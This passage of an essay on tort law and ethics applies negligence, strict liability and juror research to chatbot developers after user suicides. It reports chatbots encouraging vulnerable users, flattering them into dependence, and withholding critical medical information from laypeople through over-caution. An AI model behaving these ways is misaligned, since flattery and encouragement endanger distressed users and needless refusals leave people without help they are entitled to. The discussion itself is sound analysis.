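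Strict liability affects the activity level without requiring a court to decide what that level should be. If the developer had to pay for the four deaths that measure 3 would prevent, companion chat for under-18s would cost it an extra $52 million a year, or $10.40 for each of the 5 million users. The developer would end a service that earned less than $52 million, as in the earlier $40 million example, but this service brings in $400 million, so the added liability would not lead the developer to end it.

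However, American law seldom applies this kind of liability to a chatbot. A claim about a product's design still requires a defect. Outside product liability, courts generally reserve strict liability for activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. A service with more than 900 million weekly users is in common use. Shavell argues for abolishing the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since an activity is no less dangerous when more people do it, and found no other country that imposes this requirement.

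### The weight of lost profit

The developer knows who uses its product and for how long, so a court's lack of information does not excuse it. No moral theory treats running a service carefully as enough on its own. A consequentialist can weigh the service's total value against its total harm. A contractualist can ask whether the teenagers most at risk could reasonably reject a principle that lets companies offer them companion chat at all. A rights theorist can ask whether those teenagers gain enough from the service to justify the danger.

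The consequentialist's comparison of costs and savings depends heavily on whether the developer's lost revenue counts. Measure 3 costs 9.6 times what it saves if the developer's $400 million in lost revenue counts along with the excluded users' $100 million loss, and 1.9 times if only the users' loss counts.

Lost revenue is larger than the real loss on any view, because ending a service also frees the staff and computers that ran it. If companion chat cost $300 million a year to run, the lost profit would be only $100 million. Measure 3 would then cost $200 million, or 3.8 times what it saves.

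There are good reasons to count that profit. It benefits shareholders, some of whom are saving for retirement, and Shavell's measure of social welfare includes the benefits that injurers get from their activities. Profit can also be a sign that a product is worth more to its buyers than the resources used to make it. And it can pay for safety research or free access for people who could not afford a subscription.

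One reason to discount the developer's lost profit is that if families spend the money elsewhere, another company's shareholders gain some of what the developer's shareholders lose. A second is that profit from unwanted dependence, as in the earlier flattery example, is a poor sign of value. A third argument is that nobody may justify endangering other people by their own gain. Taken strictly, this would forbid driving for convenience, which most people accept within limits even though it endangers pedestrians.

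The first argument is the most persuasive because it gives shareholders' interests full weight and changes only the estimate of how much shareholders as a whole would lose. On this argument, the true ratio is closer to 1.9 than to 9.6, which is still too high for measure 3 to pass.

A partial restriction might do better than a ban. Suppose a daily time limit halved teenagers' use and prevented two of the four deaths. If teenagers gave up the hours they valued least, they might lose only $25 million of the $100 million. That is $12.5 million per death prevented, slightly less than the $13 million value placed on a life, so the limit would pass if lost profit did not count. But deaths may not fall in proportion to use. A limit mainly affects the heaviest users, who could be the most at risk or the most dependent on the chatbot for support.

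### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced a new system for checking ages. The change affected about 2 million of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

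The company said it was responding to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents that raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is an argument about activity level, since it implies that more careful filtering might not be enough. Futurism pointed out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits against the company nor any internal safety research. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the decision rested on evidence of harm and how much on legal and political pressure.

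Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the ban a good first step but warned that suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent could harm them. Jain also objected that the design features behind that dependence remained for adults. The two-hour limit partly addressed the risk of a sudden cutoff, but it lasted less than four weeks. None of these reports measures whether the excluded teenagers became safer, moved to other apps or lied about their age.

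### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

OpenAI twice withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raines' lawsuit. It removed the model for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored access for paying subscribers within days, after they protested. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had gained the warmth and customisation that users wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

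The announcement gave no safety reason. However, *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, says that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. Sam Altman had said publicly in October 2025 that the model was harming some users. A support group called the Human Line Project told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for over a year, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

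The 0.1% share represented about 100,000 people a day by one estimate and possibly hundreds of thousands by another. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the withdrawal. One user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the earlier protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that described being denied a choice were more likely to use the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so the percentages do not describe GPT-4o's users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed about 57,000 posts, of which 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o and another 9% were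 about its distinctive value.

Some of these objections concern how OpenAI withdrew the model. It gave users no real notice in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. A developer can have good reason to withdraw a product and still do it carelessly. Longer notice or help with the transition would address part of the complaint without keeping a dangerous model in service.

Others objected that the replacements were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies out of ten. Average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83. Crisis detection improved from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. Early in a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection,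 while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

These results support moving at least the users in danger to a newer model. They are weaker evidence of what users lost, because ten scripted messages cannot reproduce a relationship built over months. The withdrawal was also incomplete, because GPT-4o remained available to software developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some users were using that access to build their own versions. These may lack ChatGPT's safeguards, so withdrawal could increase the risk for the most attached users.

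### What distressed users stand to lose

In the UK survey for Mental Health UK, more people said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis than said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Other evidence of benefit is also largely self-reported. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* cites a study in which one in eight young people used chatbots for mental health support, and over 90% of those who did found them helpful. It also mentions 30 users of Replika, a companion app, who said it had saved their lives. That figure appears to come from a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, about 3% of whom said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

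Surveys of users also leave out people who died or gave up on the app. Trials avoid some of these problems. Keeman and Keeman cite one in which Woebot, an automated mental health chatbot, reduced young adults' symptoms of depression. But Woebot delivered structured exercises, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of companion chat. Common Sense Media likewise warns against treating it as established that AI companions relieve loneliness, despite at least two promising studies.

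Even weak evidence of benefit matters, because measure 3 prevents few deaths relative to the number of people it excludes. Suppose 3% of the 5 million excluded teenagers, or 150,000 people, would have said, like the Replika users, that a chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If one in 30,000 of them died because they lacked the chatbot, the restriction would cause five deaths and prevent four. A survey of a thousand people could not detect a benefit or a harm that small, so a developer should phase in a restriction and compare groups of users, as it could with alerts.

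### Whether fear of liability produces refusals

A developer also restricts its product when it makes a chatbot refuse to discuss a subject. Techdirt argues that if courts expand liability for failing to prevent suicide, companies may decide that talking to users about mental health is not worth the legal risk. Gringras makes a similar argument about medical questions in *Defensive AI*. A harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, but a person may never learn that a fuller answer would have saved them.

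Suppose full answers to some type of question prevent ten deaths a year and contribute to two. Users as a group are better off with the answers, but the developer has a reason to refuse if it must pay damages for the two deaths and earns nothing for preventing the ten. If courts applied negligence law perfectly, a careful developer would not have to pay for the two deaths. The pressure to refuse therefore comes from strict liability, legal costs and the fear that a court will wrongly find the developer careless. Shavell notes that such errors can lead people to take excessive precautions.

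In a preregistered study, Gringras tested six leading models and found that they withheld critical medical information from ordinary users but gave it to physicians. He describes a patient with headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. A physician who reports these symptoms is told that they suggest a tumour and call for an urgent scan, while the patient is told about eye strain from screens. This is good evidence that over-caution can endanger people, but it does not show that fear of lawsuits is the cause. Developers may instead worry that a layperson will misread a diagnosis, or the people who rate answers during training may prefer gentler ones.

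Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-5-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to give advice. This is evidence against the claim that liability is making chatbots withdraw from difficult conversations, because newer models should then engage less as lawsuits accumulate. GPT-5-mini also scored lower for safe advice, at 9.28 against 9.70, and the gap was two points in a conversation about panic attacks. Keeman and Keeman's scoring penalised advice that a professional should give, whereas Gringras would regard withholding such advice as the greater danger. They therefore disagree about which model is failing its users, but not about the direction of change. In January 2026, with at least a dozen lawsuits pending, OpenAI also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

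Commercial pressure may explain why. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) notes that users complained about GPT-5's coldness in the same month that the Raines sued over ChatGPT's warmth. A company whose chatbot refuses too often loses customers, which offsets some of the fear of being sued. The argument that lawsuits lead companies to restrict their products fits Character.AI better, since it faced several lawsuits and ended a whole service, although it attributed the decision partly to regulators.

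Refusing may also create liability. Gringras relies on the rule that someone who undertakes to help must do so carefully, and cites Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros., a 1935 New York case. A department store moved a woman who had fallen ill to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had no duty to treat her, but it had cut her off from passers-by who might have called an ambulance. A chatbot that tells a seriously ill person not to worry may similarly stop them from seeing a doctor. The comparison is much weaker if the chatbot says plainly that it cannot help and explains who can, because the user still knows they need help. A developer therefore has more legal reason to avoid false reassurance than to avoid open refusal, even when a fuller answer would have helped the user more.

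## Liability, punishment and blame after a death

The duty to take care applies before anyone is hurt. After a user has died, further rules decide whether the developer must pay. These rules can leave a careless developer owing nothing and a careful one owing millions. The table shows how they apply to measure 1 (retraining and crisis referral), the only one the Hand formula requires in the worked example.

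| Developer's conduct | What happens | Damages in negligence | Damages if the developer must pay for every death its chatbot causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips measure 1 | Nobody dies | None | None |
| Skips measure 1 | A user dies who would probably have died even with the measure | None | Yes, if the chatbot caused the death |
| Skips measure 1 | A user dies whom the measure would probably have saved | Yes | Yes |
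| Takes measure 1 | A user dies because of the chatbot | None | Yes |

### Proving that the failure caused the death

To win a negligence claim, a family must show that the death would probably not have happened if the developer had taken the precaution it skipped. Suppose the developer takes no measures and 20 users die in a year. Measure 1 would have prevented eight of those deaths. If nothing distinguishes the cases, the chance that it would have saved any particular user is 40%. No family can show that the measure would probably have saved their relative, so the developer owes the families nothing, even though the measure was worth ten times its cost.

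Some American courts avoid a similar result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance. If a doctor's carelessness took away a patient's 40% chance of survival, the family receives 40% of full damages. Under this rule, the 20 families would each receive 40% of $13 million, or $5.2 million. The total of $104 million equals the value of the eight lives that measure 1 would have saved. The developer would therefore have a strong financial reason to take the measure. But a California appeals court rejected the approach in a 1991 medical case, and few courts use it outside medicine.

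Families suing over chatbots often have better evidence than statistics, because they may have a log of what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied. They can also choose which failure to allege. If they allege that the chatbot encouraged the user, the question is whether the user would have died without that encouragement, not whether a missing safeguard would have worked. California jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it must be more than trivial, and it usually does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

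### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. In Scheffer v. Railroad Company (1881), the U.S. Supreme Court refused damages for a passenger who was hurt in a train collision and died by suicide eight months later, while mentally ill.

Courts have since made exceptions. A defendant can be liable if its negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to kill themselves. In California, a defendant that intended to cause serious emotional distress can be liable even without such an impulse, if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals and jails can be liable because they have a duty to prevent suicide among the people in their care, and the duty would mean little if a suicide automatically ruled out liability.

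Under the Third Restatement's more general test, a defendant is liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. If a developer was careless because it left suicidal users unprotected, a user's suicide is such a harm. English law has also moved away from the traditional rule. In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after a factory machine injured him nearly six years earlier.

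These exceptions fit some chatbot cases better than others. A family alleging that a chatbot caused a user's delusion can rely on the exception for mental conditions. If the user was already suicidal, the family has to argue that the chatbot made the condition worse or that the developer had a duty to protect the user. Courts have not settled whether developers have that duty.

### OpenAI's reply in Raine

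OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit relies partly on Adam's history. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI says in its filing that Adam told ChatGPT he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. This history matters because he might have died even without ChatGPT, but it does not defeat the claim if he would not have. Under the *eggshell skull rule*, a defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person must pay for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have been unharmed.

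In its filing, as reproduced by LexisNexis, OpenAI also blames "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the harm. A jury can still reduce the damages if the user was careless, although jurors may be reluctant to assign much fault to a 16-year-old in crisis.

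OpenAI would struggle to call such use unforeseeable today, because it has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But it published that estimate six months after Adam died, so the Raines need evidence of what the company knew or should have known before his death.

The more than 100 referrals to help that OpenAI cites also bear on causation, because they weaken any claim that another referral would have saved Adam. But they may support a claim that OpenAI should have alerted an adult, since they suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger.

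### Why a careful developer might still have to pay

Justice Roger Traynor made a classic argument for strict liability in his opinion in Escola v. Coca-Cola (1944), a case about a waitress injured by an exploding bottle. He reasoned that the cost of an injury can overwhelm the injured person, whereas the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. In the worked example, paying $13 million for each of the 12 deaths that remain after measure 1 would cost $1.56 per user per year.

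Few courts would award $13 million, however. Keating, in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, explains that wrongful-death damages in most American states compensate relatives for their own losses and leave out the value of the lost life to the person who died. Between 1984 and 1993, the average jury verdict in New York City was just over $1 million for a death, but over $3 million in a comparison group of non-fatal injuries.

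These amounts can defeat the purpose of strict liability. Measure 1 costs $1.25 million for each death it prevents. If families received only $1 million each, a developer would save money by skipping the measure and paying the damages. Awards have risen since the 1990s, but they can still be low when a teenager dies, because teenagers rarely have dependants. Keating concludes that regulators must set precautions against deadly risks in advance, because damages do not reliably deter those risks.

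### Compensation without fault

Someone who did nothing wrong can still owe compensation, morally as well as legally. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker is right to do this but still owes the owner for the damage. In Vincent v. Lake Erie, the 1910 case about the ship that damaged a dock in a storm, Minnesota's highest court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500.

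By the same reasoning, a developer might be right to offer a chatbot that contributes to 12 deaths a year, because it helps many more people, and still owe something to the 12 families. But users chose the chatbot and many benefit from it, whereas the cabin's owner gained nothing from the hiker's stay. The comparison is therefore stronger for someone who never used the chatbot, such as a person killed by a user it encouraged. It also supports only a duty to repair part of the harm, because the hiker can replace the furniture but a developer can compensate relatives for only some of what they have lost.

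Contractualists disagree about how to explain such a debt. The ex ante version of contractualism judges people's complaints by their prospects beforehand. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this version cannot explain why victims should be compensated for the harm they suffer, and not merely for being exposed to risk. Suppose each user in the worked example received $1.56 a year for accepting the remaining risk. If that payment made the risk worthwhile for everyone beforehand, ex ante contractualism would seem to imply that the developer owes the bereaved families nothing more and could tell them that their relative had already received $1.56. The article calls this the *callousness objection* and considers it a strong reason to prefer the ex post version.

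An ex ante contractualist could reply that people would prefer a scheme that pays their families if they die, just as they buy life insurance. This reply works for parents with young children, but less well for a 15-year-old with no dependants, who might rationally prefer the $1.56. The 15-year-old's parents could object that they face a risk of bereavement, but that risk is also tiny beforehand, so a small payment might settle their complaint too. The objection to ex ante contractualism therefore survives in the cases where the family's claim seems strongest.

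### Moral luck and agent-regret

Suppose two developers skip the same precaution, but only one has a user who dies as a result. The law makes only that developer pay, but it is less clear that the developer deserves more blame than the other. Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) discusses this problem through the example of a driver who neglects to have the brakes checked. If the driver cannot stop in time and kills a child who runs into the road, the driver will feel terrible guilt. If no child appears, the driver has little to feel guilty about, although the negligence was the same. Nagel pointed out that people commonly believe nobody is to blame for what they cannot control, yet they judge the driver very differently in the two cases. He did not think this conflict could be neatly resolved.

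Michael Zimmerman argues that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things than the lucky one, but not to a greater degree. On this view, both developers deserve equal criticism for the danger they created, though only one is also responsible for a death. This seems right, and it fits the separation of conduct from liability. The developer whose users all survived should not take their survival as evidence that it did enough.

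Luck also matters less as a company grows. A developer with a million users, each facing the same risk as users in the worked example, can expect one death every five years before any mitigation. Even if it is careless, it has about an 82% chance of a year without a death. The developer with 100 million users can expect 20 deaths a year, and its chance of a year without any is about one in 500 million. It cannot plausibly call a death bad luck, although luck may still determine which user dies.

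Bernard Williams described a further reaction, *agent-regret*, which does not depend on fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander does not. Others would try to console him but would think it strange if he recovered too easily. Susan Wolf developed the idea, arguing that a decent person takes responsibility for the consequences of their actions beyond what strict blame requires.

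A company has no feelings, but it can act as Wolf recommends. A developer that took every required measure could still investigate a user's death, tell the family what it found and use the findings to prevent other deaths. Litigation discourages this because the family may use the findings as evidence. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect. It can deny causing a death and still keep that promise, since Williams's driver was not at fault either. Attributing the death to a teenager's misuse of the product is harder to reconcile with agent-regret.

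### Control after release as a ground for blame

Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that AI companies can be morally responsible for harm to users, even though the companies cannot predict every reply their chatbots give. Their premise is that people are responsible for a harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to reduce. They compare chatbots with novels and video games, because users often treat a chatbot as a fictional character and can be deeply affected by it while knowing it is not real.

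Reports of readers' suicides followed the publication of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. But Goethe could not follow his readers' reactions or change the copies they already owned. Makers of online games can detect patterns in players' behaviour and release updates. Chatbot companies have still more control after release, because they can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the model at any time. Replika, for instance, reduced its companions' capacity for erotic role play after some of them sexually harassed users. Voinea and colleagues add that companies make harm more likely by designing chatbots to seem like real companions, with memories and expressions of affection.

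One objection is that users steer the conversation, so the company has less control over its content than a novelist has over a book. Voinea and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that monitoring tools miss sarcasm and context. They reply that a company need only foresee the general kind of harm, and that it cannot rely on users to protect themselves if it designed the product to weaken their sense of what is real. This reply is good for companion apps but has less force when an adult deliberately gets around the safeguards of a general assistant.

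The ability to monitor conversations is also a weaker reason to hold a company responsible than the argument suggests. An email provider could scan its customers' messages for signs of danger, but few people would hold it responsible for every threat it missed. A better reason to treat a chatbot company differently is that its own system writes half of the conversation.

Voinea and colleagues start from the principle that a company is to blame if it failed to take reasonable steps. Even if their argument succeeds, a company that took those steps is not to blame for the deaths that remain. They recognise that reasonable care might require withdrawing a chatbot that keeps causing grave harm despite serious mitigation. In their view, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the chatbot's benefits, whether safer alternatives exist and the company's incentive to keep users engaged.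 They do not explain how to weigh these factors, so their argument does not settle how much mitigation is enough.

### Punitive damages and the Pinto memo

To win punitive damages in California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, even if it kills someone. When the defendant is a company, a senior manager must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. California does not allow punitive damages in a wrongful-death claim, but the dead person's estate can seek them in a separate claim for wrongs the person suffered before dying.

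The best-known example is Grimshaw v. Ford. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million. In 1981 an appeals court upheld that amount, citing Ford's "conscious and callous disregard of public safety".

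*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, shows that Ford prepared its famous memo for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The popular account misdescribes the memo as Ford's calculation that paying damages to burned Pinto owners would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a repair. The figures covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the industry, and concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions like Grimshaw's. The memo valued a life at $200,000, which was based on the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, not a forecast of what Ford would pay in court. The trial judge excluded the memo, so the jury did not base its award on it.

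The correction does not clear Ford, because the jury heard other evidence, including crash tests in which fuel tanks leaked and estimates of how little a safer design would cost. From this it could conclude that Ford's managers knew of the danger and chose to save money. A court could award punitive damages against a chatbot developer on similar evidence, such as proof that executives knew of a lethal fault and put off a cheap repair. If the Raines can prove their allegation that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to launch GPT-4o sooner, it would be relevant to such an award.

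### Whether jurors punish the calculation itself

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react when a company weighs the costs and benefits of a safety measure, as in the Hand formula. Almost 500 adults who were eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement, and then considered punitive damages against it. Viscusi varied whether the company had compared the improvement's costs and benefits before deciding, and what value it placed on a life.

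The participants tended to award more against the company when it had analysed the risk, and using a higher value of life in the analysis increased the awards instead of reducing them. Viscusi suggests that the company's figure acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Participants who saw that the company valued a life at several million dollars may have thought that only a larger penalty would get its attention.

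This gives companies a bad incentive. In the worked example, a developer that values a life at $13 million adopts measure 1, but one that values a life at $1 million does not, because the measure costs $10 million and the lives it would save are worth only $8 million at that value. If jurors react as Viscusi's participants did, they may punish the developer that used the higher figure more severely when it rejects another measure. A developer that fears this reaction has a reason not to write down such calculations, and perhaps not to make them.

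The experiment is limited because its participants read short summaries instead of hearing a full trial. Judges can also reduce a jury's award, as in Grimshaw. But a case against General Motors suggests that the problem is real. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Unlike the jury in Grimshaw, these jurors saw a cost calculation, in which a company engineer had multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 and divided the result by 41 million vehicles to get about $2.40 per vehicle. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

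Viscusi treats the jurors' reaction as a mistake, and has proposed legal protection for companies that analyse risks using a suitably high value of life. But the jurors may reject the Hand formula for deadly risks, as Keating does. They would then be applying a stricter moral standard than the one economists find in negligence law, and better instructions on cost-benefit analysis would not change their minds. The results do not show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer that follows the Hand formula exactly cannot be sure that a jury will accept its conduct.

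### The Character.AI settlements and bankruptcy

No jury decided these questions in the first major chatbot cases. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, agreed to settle Garcia and several related suits. According to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the cases concerned injuries to underage users, including two suicides. Judge Conway, who had earlier allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, dismissed the case on January 7. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that the terms are confidential and that the settlements are not admissions of wrongdoing.

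A settlement can spare a family years of litigation and public scrutiny of their child's private life. It also leaves other developers without a ruling on which safeguards were missing, whether they would have helped, or how much care was enough. Outsiders can infer little from the companies' payment, since a defendant may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs or bad publicity.

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells its business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the filings,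 legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them.

The company's accounts show that it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability destroys otherwise healthy AI companies.

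Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful when the damages could exceed what the company owns. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million has an even chance of owing $60 million in damages, and a $15 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $30 million, so the Hand formula requires the precaution. But the start-up can lose only the $20 million it has, so its expected loss is $10 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Strict liability would not change this, because the company still could not pay the full damages. Regulation can help if it requires the precaution, or enough insurance, before the company offers the product.

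Bankruptcy can also leave injured people with little compensation. A filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company, and injury claims usually rank behind loans secured by its assets. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so claimants may still pursue a wealthier one, such as Google, if they can show it shares responsibility.

Character.AI remained open to users after the filing. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and would close the platform if no buyer made a suitable offer. Closure would end both the risks of its companion chat and any support it gives, but the reason would be financial rather than a court's finding that the remaining risk was too high. According to Bot Mutiny, a coalition of state attorneys general has told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address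 child safety, age checks and privacy. The court could therefore influence how a buyer runs the service, although its main task is to deal with the company's debts.

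## Arguments that the two standards agree, and that they differ

Several general arguments address whether law and ethics require an AI developer to take the same precautions, without comparing every legal standard with every moral theory. Some concern verdicts (which precautions the developer must take), and others concern reasons (why it must take them). The same argument can be right about verdicts and wrong about reasons, or the reverse.

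### "Reasonable" as a moral word

The legal theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky regard torts, the group of legal wrongs that includes negligence, as real wrongs that one person does to another. Geistfeld (2020), in *Tort Law and Civil Recourse*, reports their conclusion that tort law exists to forbid some kinds of mistreatment and to give the victims a way to seek redress. Their work suggests a simple argument that law and ethics agree:

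1. Negligence is a way of mistreating someone.
2. The law describes this mistreatment as a failure to take reasonable care, and usually leaves a jury to decide what that means.
3. "Reasonable" is a moral word. Anyone who calls a developer's conduct unreasonable is saying that the developer ought to have done more.
4. A jury that decides whether a developer was negligent is therefore applying morality.

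Goldberg and Zipursky do not go this far. In *Recognizing Wrongs*, they define a tort as conduct that an authoritative legal source has recognised as a wrong, so some moral wrongs may not be torts. If a judge rules that a developer had no duty to alert a user's family, the jury never considers whether the developer should have alerted them.

A common objection is that morality has little to do with suits against companies. *In Defense of a Liberal Justice Theory of Torts* describes the view that courts often hold large organisations liable to compensate victims and deter accidents, and that the companies pass the cost on to insurers and customers. But this objection is mostly about liability. A jury in a negligence case must still find that the company should have acted differently, whoever eventually pays.

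A more damaging objection to the third premise is that "reasonable" might simply mean "usual". *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) reports three online experiments that tested this. In the largest, 217 people considered 13 quantities, such as how many weeks someone waits for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average amount, another the ideal, and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group imagined they were jurors and gave the "legally reasonable" amount. For the wait before trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal, 11 for the reasonable and just under 10 for the legally reasonable. For both reasonableness groups, the mean answer was between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. The two smaller experiments, on everyday quantities such as hours of television, had similar results.

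One of the thirteen was the share of profits that a car maker spends on additional safety features. People put the average at 13%, the ideal at 22% and the legally reasonable share at 18%. This suggests that jurors would require companies to do more than they think companies usually do, but less than they would like. The group that judged what was simply "reasonable" gave 32%, well above the ideal, but each group had about 54 people, so this exception could easily be due to chance.

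Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the evidence counts against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and "a demanding moral criterion" as accounts of what ordinary people mean by "reasonable". But people can fall short of an ideal without doing wrong. It might be ideal to give away half of one's income, but few people think it is a duty. People's judgments of what is reasonable may therefore fall below the ideal and still match what they think morality requires.

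Baumgartner and Kneer give the third premise more support. They used machine-learning models to classify how ordinary people use "reasonable" in writing, and found that people mostly use it to evaluate something rather than to describe what is typical. But an evaluation need not be moral, since people also speak of a reasonable price.

### What moves jurors' verdicts

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested whether custom or cost influences judgments of negligence more. Participants read short cases and a standard jury instruction from Delaware. In one case, a company that hauled chemicals had bought trucks without reinforced sides, and a man suffered burns in a crash. Participants learned that either 10% or 90% of companies in its position would have bought the safer trucks, which would have cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more and saved society $50,000 in expected losses.

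Across four experiments by Jaeger, participants found the defendant negligent 77.3% of the time when 90% of others would have taken the precaution, and 50.5% of the time when only 10% would have. Two of the experiments also varied the precaution's cost, which made almost no difference. Participants found negligence 66.5% of the time when the precaution cost less than it saved, and 63.3% when it cost more. In one of the two, the precaution cost either nine times what it saved or a ninth of it, and Jaeger still found no effect.

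Information about custom may have distracted people from cost, so Jaeger left custom out of five later experiments, reported in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025). Each of 1,046 people read one case and rated the defendant's negligence from 1 to 8. The cheap version of the precaution always cost less than the expected harm, and the expensive version always cost more. Someone who followed the Hand formula would therefore have changed their rating in response to the cost of the precaution, but not in response to the probability of harm.

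| Case | People | Mean rating, cheap / expensive precaution | Mean rating, high / low probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer causes a landslide | 214 | 5.9 / 4.3 | 5.6 / 4.7 |
| Individual's cricket field has no netting | 199 | 7.0 / 6.2 | 6.8 / 6.3 |
| Company's cricket field has no netting | 209 | no significant difference | 7.2 / 6.5 |
| Farmer, with different figures | 215 | 5.5 / 4.7 | 5.8 / 4.4 |
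| Farmer, with the cost-benefit result stated | 209 | 6.3 / 5.0 | 6.1 / 5.1 |

Cost influenced the ratings in four of the five experiments, which qualifies the earlier finding. But probability influenced them in all five, even when the text stated what cost-benefit analysis recommended. In one version of the landslide case, the farmer could have spent $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of destroying a $4,000 barn. Although the precaution would have been extremely wasteful, 44% of participants considered the farmer negligent for not taking it.

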